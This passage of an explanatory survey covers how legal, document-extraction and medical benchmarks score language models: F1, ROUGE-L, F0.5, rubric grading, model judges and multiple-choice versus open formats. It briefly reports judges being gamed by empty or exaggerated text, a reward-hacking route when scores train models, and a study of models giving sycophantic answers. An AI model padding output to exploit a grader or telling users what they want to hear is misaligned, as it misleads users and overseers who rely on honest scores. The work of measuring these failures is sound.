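Chat models usually return text without a confidence score for each passage, so researchers cannot adjust them to a chosen recall in the same way. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 19 language models each full test contract with one question at a time and told them to reply "no related clause" if nothing in the contract matched, which was the case for about 70% of the questions.

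The F1 that Liu and colleagues use counts a reply as correct only if it contains the whole gold passage. Extra text around a correct clause does not lower the score, but any passage returned for an absent clause counts as a false positive. A program that always returned the entire contract would therefore have perfect recall, a precision of 30% and an F1 of 0.46. Twelve of the 19 models scored below 0.48, at best slightly better than this program. Liu and colleagues also report the average Jaccard similarity for clauses that are present, which would be close to zero for this program.

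| Model | F1 | Jaccard similarity | False "no related clause" rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 0.472 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 0.340 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.458 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.506 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0% |

Gemini seldom overlooked a clause and had the highest Jaccard similarity, yet its F1 was well below GPT 4.1's. Liu and colleagues also report F2, which gives more weight to recall, and precision and recall can be calculated from the two scores. Both models had a recall of about 0.7, but GPT 4.1's precision was about 0.60 and Gemini's about 0.38. Gemini must have returned a passage for nearly half of the clauses that were absent, compared with about a fifth for GPT 4.1.

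The rule about covering the whole passage may also explain why Qwen3 14B's F1 fell from 0.473 to 0.387 when it reasoned before answering, even though its Jaccard similarity rose from 0.400 to 0.421. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning overcomplicates simple tasks. The model may instead have trimmed its answers, which would remove irrelevant words but sometimes cut part of the gold passage. Short answers can therefore lower the score here, although they raise it in LawBench.

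*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models on all 510 contracts, three times each. It measured how often a model reported an absent clause and how often it missed one that was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the content of each correctly detected clause with the gold answer.

| Model | Absent clauses reported | Present clauses missed | Accuracy | Found clauses with wrong content |
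| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 85.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 87.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 89.0% | 56.5% |

Llama had the highest accuracy but missed the most clauses. The rates imply that a contract has, on average, about 13 of the 41 clause types. Because most types are absent, accuracy favours a model that reports few clauses. On an average contract, Gemini would raise about five false alarms and miss at most one clause, while Llama would raise two false alarms and miss two clauses. A lawyer who reads every passage the model returns would probably prefer Gemini, despite its lower accuracy.

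Content error rates ranged from 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations, and from 29% to 35% for dates and periods, under a strict standard. The judge rejected an answer that dropped an exception or changed "shall" to "may", and most of the errors concerned the scope of a clause. To show whether a model tends to add conditions or leave them out, Yadav and Gurugubelli subtract the share of errors with a missing condition from the share with an extra one. Of two systems with almost the same error rate, about 52%, one more often added conditions and the other more often left them out. This difference matters to a company checking its own duties, because a dropped obligation and an invented one lead to different problems.

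### Comparing lists of records

With schemas, the program must also decide which of the model's records to compare with which gold record. Suppose Chen's stolen goods are a phone worth 1,800 yuan, a phone worth 1,600 and a laptop worth 3,000. The model lists the laptop and then the 1,800-yuan phone, both with the right values, and omits the other phone.

A program that compares records by position matches the laptop with the first phone and the first phone with the second. Only the value "phone" agrees, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/6 and F1 is 0.20. Record alignment pairs each record with its best counterpart before scoring. The model's four values are then all correct, and the gold answer has six, so precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. The order of a list of stolen goods has no meaning, so the aligned score is fairer.

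The missing phone is an omission, because the document contains the information and the output does not. An invention is a value for something the document does not state, such as a serial number for the laptop. The schema needs a way to mark a field as empty, usually the special value "null", so that the program can tell the two errors apart. If the gold answer for "serial number" is null and the model fills in a number, the program can count an invention.

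A model can score high on individual fields and still get many records wrong. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) had models extract five to nine values from short workplace messages, such as requests for sick leave. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a field-level F1 that gives partial credit for similar values, but only about 52% of its 995 records were entirely correct. A payroll system that accepts only fully correct records would have to send the rest to a person.

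### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks published in 2026 share the name *ExtractBench*. Contextual AI released one in February, and LlamaIndex, which sells a document extraction service, released the other in July.

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting the contents of 35 PDF documents as JSON. The schema specifies a metric for each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount must fall within a small tolerance, and a language model judges whether two names refer to the same company. A language model also aligns the records in lists. Output that a program cannot read or that does not fit the schema scores zero on every field.

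| Documents | Fields in the schema | Average pages | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 60 | 0% | 0% |

No model produced valid output for any of the seven financial reports. These reports account for 84% of the fields, so they lower the overall result to 4.6% correct. The result is 28.0% without them and 72.9% among valid outputs alone.

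The credit agreements were by far the longest documents, but the four models that could open them got 81% to 87% of the fields right, so length was not the main obstacle. Both Claude models scored zero on these agreements because their interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. The scoring counts each list in the schema as one field, so in the sports results a list of athletes can fail because of its structure even when most of its names and times are right.

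*ExtractBench*, LlamaIndex's benchmark (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), tests 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, including invoices, tax forms and lists of creditors. It computes a single F1 over all values. Numbers must match exactly, and no language model acts as judge. A program converts dates to one format, then aligns the records to minimize mismatched values, so the order of the records does not affect the score.

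An empty field counts the same as an omitted one. A wrong value in an ordinary field lowers both precision and recall, while a missing record lowers only recall and an extra record lowers only precision. A large gap between precision and recall therefore indicates missing or extra records rather than misread values.

The table shows F1 for documents of up to 10 pages and for those of more than 50 pages. The longer group has only 20 documents.

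| System | F1, short | F1, long | Precision, long | Recall, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which ranks first overall with 95.6, is LlamaIndex's own product. The company also chose the documents, wrote the schemas and prepared the gold answers. It published the data and scoring code, so competitors can check the result, but the ranking deserves less weight than one from an independent tester. Gemini's lower score on long documents is more informative, because LlamaIndex's interest in promoting its own product does not explain why Gemini's precision stayed high while its recall fell sharply.

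### Pointing to the source

Anyone checking an extracted value needs to know where it came from. In CUAD's original task, the answer is a location in the contract. A chat model that fills in a schema returns only the value, and a figure such as 50,000 may appear a dozen times in a contract.

LlamaIndex's benchmark scores source identification separately. A value earns credit for its source only if the value is correct and the system also identifies the right page or, on a stricter measure, draws a box around the right words. The system's box and the gold box must have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5, computed as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus had an F1 of 84.9 for pages but only 46.4 for words. A box of the right size around a single word fails if it is too far to the side by more than a third of its width, so some of the lost points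 may come from boxes that a human checker would find good enough.

The general-purpose models and coding agents scored zero on both measures because they do not return locations by default. In their printed prompts, Zhang and colleagues ask these systems only for the values, so the zeros do not show that the models could not name the page if asked.

### Poor reading or poor delivery

A model that returns a quarter of a list may have failed to read the rest, or it may have read everything and stopped writing early. Much of the evidence suggests that the problem is in writing the output. In Contextual AI's test on financial reports, six models each failed on seven reports, for a total of 42 failures. In 20 of these, the model wrote JSON with an extra comma before a closing bracket, which a strict parser rejects. In another 19, it returned nothing. The 20 attempts with the extra comma scored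 zero regardless of how many figures the model had extracted correctly.

Gemini's results on LlamaIndex's long documents look similar. Most of the values it returned were right, but it missed most of the records. One list in the benchmark has 26,725 rows, and one list of creditors requires 86,242 values, far more than a model can be expected to write in a single reply. Coding agents avoid this limit by writing a script that reads the document and saves the result to a file. Codex with GPT-5.5 returned output for all 370 documents and scored 90.3 on the group with more than 150 fields, which includes tax returns with over 1,300. Many fields on a tax return are blank, and a correct null earns credit, so these forms are easier than their size suggests. Even so, the result is good evidence that language models can handle large schemas.

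Delivery explains only part of the problem. More than a quarter of the fields in Contextual AI's valid outputs were wrong, even though those outputs came mostly from the easier documents. Ferguson and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy on the hard documents once the formatting works. A long list also gives a model more chances to attach a value to the wrong record, a reading error that appears only when the output is long.

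Ferguson and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated their experiment with each provider's schema enforcement feature, which is meant to prevent broken JSON by blocking every token that would violate the schema as the model writes. Valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as too complex. GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

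In Tenckhoff and colleagues' experiment, enforcing a schema that was already in the prompt cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18 across all models. Missing values and fields fell from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and surplus fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of that rise must come from replies that had previously failed and so had no values to count. But for one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the number of fully correct records fell from 433 to 364, even though almost none of its replies had failed before. Because enforcement prevents a model from leaving out a field, the model may fill it with a guess.

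A benchmark builder could separate errors in reading a report from errors in writing out the answers by asking for the same 369 fields twice, once in a single reply and once in groups of 20. If the model scores much higher with the smaller groups, it can find the information but cannot deliver it all at once. Removing surplus commas before scoring would be an even simpler check. A company that loads financial reports into a database needs the model to do both tasks well, but it can remove a comma with a few lines of code, whereas finding a misread revenue figure requires someone to go back to the report.

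## Generation: scoring free text

Lawyers, doctors and analysts deliver much of their work as free text, such as letters of advice, discharge summaries and company reports, so generation is the task format closest to professional work. To advise a client before sentencing, a model has to decide which points matter, leave out the rest and explain them in a way the client can act on. A list of options would make some of these decisions for the model. Testing the same question in both formats can measure how much the list helps.

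This freedom also makes generation the hardest format to score. Two good letters to Chen may share almost no sentences, and a letter worded much like a good one may contain a disastrous mistake. Older benchmarks compare the wording of the model's text with that of a gold answer. In newer ones, a language model often checks whether the text covers a list of points written by experts.

### ROUGE-L

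ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of words without rearranging the others. The longest common subsequence is the longest one that both texts contain. If it has L words, the model's text has m and the gold answer has n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and their harmonic mean is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

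Suppose the gold answer is "The contract is void" and the model writes "The contract is not void". Deleting "not" makes the two sentences identical, so their longest common subsequence, L, is 4 words long. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4, and ROUGE-L is 8/9, or about 0.89.

| Model's answer | Correct? | L | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The contract is void | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| The contract is not void | No | 4 | 0.89 |
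| The contract is valid | No | 3 | 0.75 |
| The agreement has no legal effect | Yes | 1 | 0.20 |

Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L takes word order into account. "Chen sued Zhao" and "Zhao sued Chen" have a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 0.33.

In a long answer, a serious error can have even less effect on the score. One LawBench question is how long the police may take to issue a report on a fatal traffic accident. In English translation, the first sentence of the gold answer has 37 words, including the correct limit of ten days. If "ten" is changed to "thirty", the sentence still has a ROUGE-L of 0.97 against the original, while the correct reply "Ten days" scores 0.10.

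### LawBench's generation results

The table shows zero-shot scores on LawBench's five generation tasks. Proofreading uses F0.5, and the other four use ROUGE-L.

| Model | Recitation | Article from a scenario | Summarising | Consultation | Proofreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 29.1 | 29.7 | 34.8 | 24.3 | 35.0 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 43.1 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 20.2 | 31.0 |
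| GPT-4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 37.9 | 19.7 | 12.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 13.0 | 14.1 | 33.6 | 19.3 | 36.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | 12.0 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 17.5 | 33.2 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 25.2 | 22.2 | 54.3 | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| LexiLaw | 17.0 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| StableBeluga2 | 14.6 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 13.4 | 7.7 |

The consultation scores range from 13 to 24, but these are ROUGE-L scores, not percentages of correct advice. Wisdom-Interrogatory scored slightly higher than GPT-4, although it did far worse on case analysis. Fei and colleagues attribute its lead over the other legal models to its layout, since it followed the instruction to give the answer first and then the legal basis. They also warn that ROUGE-L may not correlate well with human judgments of quality.

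ROUGE-L suits article recitation better, because a correct answer reproduces the article's wording. Wisdom-Interrogatory, which its developers had trained on many statutes, did best. GPT-4 sometimes invented the content of an article or answered as if the law did not exist.

The metric also depends on a good gold answer. In one LawBench summarising example, a newspaper reports that residents told it at around 9 a.m. about a fire that had started at about 8:33. The gold summary wrongly gives the time of the fire as around 9, so a model that gave the correct time would lose points.

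### Proofreading and F0.5

In the proofreading task, a model receives a sentence from a legal document and returns a corrected version. A program works out which edits the model made and compares them with the gold edits to get precision and recall. With β = 0.5, the general F-measure becomes

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose a document has ten errors. One model corrects five of them and changes nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another corrects all ten but also makes ten unnecessary changes, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but the first model has an F0.5 of 0.83 and the second has 0.56.

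GPT-4 scored 12.5 on this task, compared with Qwen's 35.0. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4 was good at correcting errors but also rewrote passages that were already right, which Qwen mostly left alone. If the score pools all edits and GPT-4 corrected every error, a score of 12.5 would mean a precision of about 10%, or about nine unwanted edits for every correct one.

Some of those edits may have been harmless. The gold answer contains one particular correction, so an equally good alternative counts as an error. The program also treats the whole reply as the corrected sentence, so an opening like "Here is the corrected version" would count as an unwanted insertion. GPT-4's score rose to 18.3 when it was given one solved example, possibly because the example led it to leave out such remarks. A law firm would still have reason to prefer the model that makes fewer edits, because someone has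 to check every change to a contract.

### Rubrics and model judges

Metrics that compare meaning rather than exact words do not fully solve the problem. BERTScore, for example, matches words using numerical representations of their meaning in context. *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to score drafts of court judgments. SaulLM-7B, a small legal model, scored 84.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 79.2, although across the benchmark's 13 tasks SaulLM-7B averaged 45.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 65.2. SaulLM-7B may have scored higher on the drafts because it was better at imitating the style of a judgment.

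A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a number of points. Each criterion describes something a good answer contains or a bad one does. Here is a short, invented rubric for the letter to Chen.

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Advises Chen to return the two phones or pay for them | +3 |
| Explains that repaying Zhao may shorten the sentence | +2 |
| Mentions the forged identity card as a separate offence | +1 |
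| Advises Chen to destroy evidence | −6 |

The letter can earn these points in any wording. A person can check the letter against the criteria, as someone did for LegalBench's explanations using a written guide, but this takes a lot of expert time. Many benchmark builders therefore use a model judge, a language model that receives the question, rubric and answer, then decides how many points to award.

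### PLawBench

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *PLawBench*, which has 850 questions about Chinese law, three types of task and about 12,500 criteria. They argue that ROUGE-L does not capture professional legal standards.

| Task | Questions | What the model writes | What earns points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public consultation | 60 | Questions to a client who has left out important facts | Asking about each missing fact |
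| Case analysis | 750 | A conclusion, the relevant facts, the reasoning and the statutes | Specified points in each part |
| Document drafting | 40 | A statement of claim or defence, based on a client's disorganised story | Sound facts, claims, procedure and form |

Thirty-nine legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers. All were practising lawyers or doctoral candidates who had passed the national legal qualification exam. Each question took about three hours, and 17 of the most reliable experts led the checking. Professors from two universities then audited a random fifth of the cases.

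The rubrics test whether a model can work out steps that a closed question would reveal. In a consultation about a loan, a model earns three points for asking whether a particular person signed the IOU. In some case analysis questions, a model earns points for reasoning only if its steps come in the right order. In a dispute over images made with AI, for example, the model must establish that copyright protects the images before discussing whether anyone infringed it.

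Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a rubric with an answer about a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and then won a lottery. A judge without a rubric gave the answer 76.5 out of 80. With the rubric, the score was 49, because the answer omitted a required statute and part of the analysis. This is a single example chosen to make the point, but it shows that a judge without a rubric can miss omissions in a fluent answer.

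To choose a judge, the team compared scores from three language models with scores from human experts. At least three experts scored each answer. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each model's scores and the experts'.

| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

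Individual experts' scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average, slightly inflated because the average includes their own scores. Gemini, which the team chose, therefore agreed with the experts about as well as an individual expert did on consultation, but less well on drafting. GPT-5.1's results show that a judge can grade one kind of text well and another poorly.

The team tested 24 models, the newest from late 2025. Scores are the percentage of available points.

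| Model | Overall | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4 | 70.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.8 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 |

GPT-5.2's first place is doubtful. Its published drafting average, 68.6, is higher than both of its component scores, 58.3 for claims and 63.4 for defences. With the correct average, 60.8, its overall score would be 67.4, slightly below GPT-5's. Gemini's rank should also be treated with some caution because Gemini graded its own answers.

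Scores for each part of the work are more useful than the ranking. In case analysis, the models earned 68% to 92% of the points for stating the facts but only 16% to 54% of those for citing statutes. Several cited laws that were no longer in force. In drafting, some models wrote the lawsuit a client asked for even when the client had no right to sue. ROUGE-L would not have shown any of these weaknesses.

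### Many small classification tasks

Rubric grading turns one generation task into many small classification tasks. For each criterion, the judge answers a question such as "Does the letter advise Chen to return the phones?" Many rubrics allow only yes or no, while PLawBench also allows partial credit. The model still writes free text, but the scoring has the same limits as other closed formats.

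One limit of a rubric is its fixed list of criteria. A letter to Chen gets no points for identifying a flaw in the police evidence that the rubric's author did not think of. False statements also lose no points unless a criterion covers them. A rubric with only positive criteria therefore measures recall, weighted by points, and ignores precision, which favors long answers that mention everything. PLawBench subtracts points for some harmful or vague questions in a consultation, but a model that asks 25 questions still has more chances to meet a criterion than one that asks ten.

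Scoring free text also involves borderline cases. Two careful readers may disagree about whether the phrase "make peace with Zhao" in a letter to Chen counts as advice to pay for the phones.

Judge errors also affect the total score. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of criteria, whether or not the answer meets them, and every criterion has equal weight. An answer that meets 80% of the criteria will on average score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and one that meets 40% will score 44%. The better answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 24. If the errors are random, a long rubric averages them out enough to rank answers reliably, but adding criteria won't help if they are of a kind the judge consistently misreads.

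### How often model judges are wrong

*PRBench* (2025), a rubric benchmark for finance and law, has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by professionals. It tested models as judges by comparing their verdicts on single criteria with those of two experts, using replies to 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa between model and expert was about 0.60 for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kappa between the two experts was 0.59, so o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.59 also shows that professionals often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

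Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three newer models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics assess chatbot replies. The models' verdicts matched the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of criteria.

Judges can also be too generous or too strict. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 or more with human experts' scores, yet its average scores were higher in all ten comparisons. Correlation does not detect such a bias. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite bias in the judging of research plans. The model judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria that experts considered unmet, but were stricter than the experts about when a criterion was met. Benchmark builders should therefore compare the average scores of judges and experts as well as their correlation.

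### Attempts to improve the judging

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of writing text. They took the 84 errors on graded scales that Jev made with the most confidence and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. 96% of these verdicts gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than using the best one, and more expensive models repeated nearly all the same errors.

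Some of these "errors" may come from doubtful labels. Of the 84 items, 72 had more than one human rater, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. A language model that differs from the human label on such an item isn't necessarily wrong.

Giving the judge better information seems to help more. *RAVEL* (2026) found that, on writing tasks, a good reference answer improved a judge's agreement with human preferences by up to 36%, while the rubric and a list of desirable traits improved it by 11% to 13.5%. For professional texts, this means paying experts to write good answers as well as criteria, as Shi and colleagues did.

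A model judge that agrees well with people can still be easy to exploit. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered texts without adding useful content, for example by appending empty sentences or exaggerating every claim. Model judges correlated best with human ratings, but such changes could raise the scores they gave. Xu and colleagues propose metrics that estimate how much more information a text shares with the gold answer to its own question than with answers to other questions. Empty sentences fit every question equally well, so they should not raise the score. These metrics were much harder to manipulate, which matters most when developers use the scores to train models.

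Graders can also choose the better of two answers instead of using a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers either scored the documents with an expert rubric or chose the better document in each pair. The document of higher intended quality won 67% of the direct comparisons but only 54% of the comparisons based on rubric scores, with ties counted as half. When the team combined the lawyers' judgments for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for direct comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. With only three levels to rank, small differences can change this correlation a lot, so the percentages are a more cautious measure of the gap between the two methods.

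The rubrics did poorly partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. Direct comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment instead of 4.7. Eight model judges likewise identified the better document more often by direct comparison.

However, the better documents were usually longer, and the lawyers may have been responding to length. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more judgments after reversing which document in a pair was longer. They estimate, under a simplifying assumption, that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. Longer legal documents may be better because they cover more exceptions, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias. Direct comparison seems a good way for a law firm to choose between two systems, but it does not show which part of a document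 is wrong. A lawyer deciding what to check in a model's drafts would learn more from a rubric.

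## The same question in closed and open form

A model may do better on a multiple-choice test than on an essay because choosing is easier than writing, or because the essay covers harder material. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the same questions twice, with and without the options. Most models score lower without the options, but the drop ranges from a few points to 40, and on some tests the score rises. Much of this variation comes from how researchers prepare the questions and grade the free answers.

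### Answer matching

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple way to grade free answers. The model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the gold answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't have to solve the question itself, so its task is usually easier than that of a judge without a gold answer.

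They first used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how closely several scoring methods agreed with that program when grading a small Qwen model's answers. Agreement is measured with Scott's π, which is closely related to Cohen's kappa and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
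| --- | --- |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| A separate true/false question about each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

When multiple choice and the program gave different results, 85% of the time the model had chosen the right option for a problem it got wrong in open form. The true/false questions gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% and 52%), but the two methods often differed on which problems the model had solved. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two formats measure the same ability.

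Chandak and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many of these questions make little sense without their options. For example, "Which of the following is true?" would have countless correct answers. Two people marked the questions that were specific enough and had only one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. They also graded the free answers by hand, using web searches and calculators. The best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other.

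### Medical exam questions

Medicine has the most paired experiments on professional material. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on medical questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the models scored an average of 39.4 points lower and people scored 22.3 points lower. More than half of the models' drop could therefore come from open questions being harder for anyone.

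The gap can also shrink as a model improves. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports two rounds of tests on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 88% with answer options and 68% without them in the first round, then 94% and 82% in the second.

Three experiments from 2026 used larger sets of questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) took questions from US licensing exams, Indian entrance exams and a US exam-preparation site, and removed the options. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only cases that ask for a diagnosis, and gave the model the clinical findings over several turns in both formats. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite exam questions in open form and discard those that depended on their options, such as those that ask for "all of the following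 except".

| Experiment | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, 12 models | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| Fang and colleagues, 7 models | 76.9% | 57.0% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues, 3 large models | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues, 3 small medical models | 64.2% | 71.3% |

The choice of models does not explain these differences. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, fell from 78.8% to 38.8% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test but rose from 64.6% to 69.9% in Cocchieri and colleagues' test. Both tests drew heavily on the same two exam collections.

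The grading rules probably explain part of the contrast. Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free answer with the single gold answer, so it could reject a different answer that was also correct. Cocchieri and colleagues' first grader saw all the options and picked the one closest to the free answer. If several options were similar, it had to prefer the most medically correct one, so it could mark a vague answer correct. A second grader could accept answers that matched no option. In one published example, the question depended on a photograph that the model had not received. The model guessed iron-deficiency anaemia, and the grader accepted this as a valid alternative.

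Some models also seem to have reasoned much less without the options. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal's token counts, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without, including the prompt. A long patient history takes up most of those 180 tokens, so the model can have written little more than its answer. Of the 12 models, the two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But in Fang and colleagues' results, weighted by the size of their five datasets, MedGemma 27B lost about 15 points and a newer 4B version about 12, the two smallest losses of the seven models. MedGemma's large losses in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study are therefore more likely due to the lack of written reasoning than to medical training.

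The 30-point gap between the formats therefore does not hold for medical questions in general. Fang and colleagues' 20-point gap may be a better guide for diagnosis, where a question usually has a definite answer even without its options. Even in diagnosis, the loss ranged from 14 points on Indian entrance exam questions to 35 on a set of public dermatology cases.

### Law examinations

Law exams often contain both closed and open questions, but the two parts usually cover different material, so they don't isolate the effect of format. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reviews earlier tests on bar exams and reports that models commonly did well on multiple-choice questions and worse on written work. Legal specialists found some of the models' written submissions incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. But drafting a petition requires different knowledge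 from answering questions about legal rules, so some of the difference in results would remain even if both parts were open.

The 12 LegalBench tasks that require both a conclusion and an explanation come closer to a paired test, but the explanation involves different work as well as a different format, because it has to contain more than the conclusion.

Comparing models with people is also difficult. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss law exams with open and multiple-choice questions, tested people on some of the open questions but did not compare their scores with the models' because law students write concisely under time limits that the models did not have. The judge's instructions were also designed for model answers, and its scores matched expert opinion less well on human answers. On 30 multiple-choice questions, a jurist with doctoral-level training appeared to outperform the reasoning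 models of the time, but results from one person on 30 questions are weak evidence.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a larger comparison, but only in open form. On essays from the Thai bar exam, eight models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and 42 students averaged 12.0, both below the usual pass mark of 15. The models did worst on a question about partners' liability to outsiders, where the main difficulty was recognising that the rules on internal management didn't apply. A multiple-choice version might have listed the right rule, but no one has shown how much this would have helped the models or the students.

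### When models do better without options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form, including 50 from MMLU and 70 on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open ones. Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once through a program that combined several of its replies. Combining replies barely changed the totals.

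On MMLU, the models scored 85.4% with options and 76.2% without them. Every model scored higher with the options, by 7 to 11 points. On sycophancy, for which the table gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic, every model did better without them.

| Model | With options | Without options | Gain without options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 points |
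| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 points |

Gringras suggests that a multiple-choice item shows the model a ready-made sycophantic answer, which it would otherwise have to write itself. This explanation is plausible but untested. A different grader also scored the open answers, so part of the gain could come from lenient grading. But leniency alone would not easily explain why Claude gained 33 points and GPT-5.2 only three, unless the grader treated the two models' writing very differently.

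The result is relevant to professional benchmarks because a tempting wrong option can similarly mislead a model. Suppose a client tells a lawyer that a contract is surely void, and one of the options is "The contract is void". A model might choose that option, although it would have given balanced advice in its own words. Removing the options can therefore make a question easier as well as harder.

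### What the options contribute

Random guessing explains only part of the largest medical gap. A model that can produce 50.9% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score

50.9 + 49.1 / 4 = 63.2%

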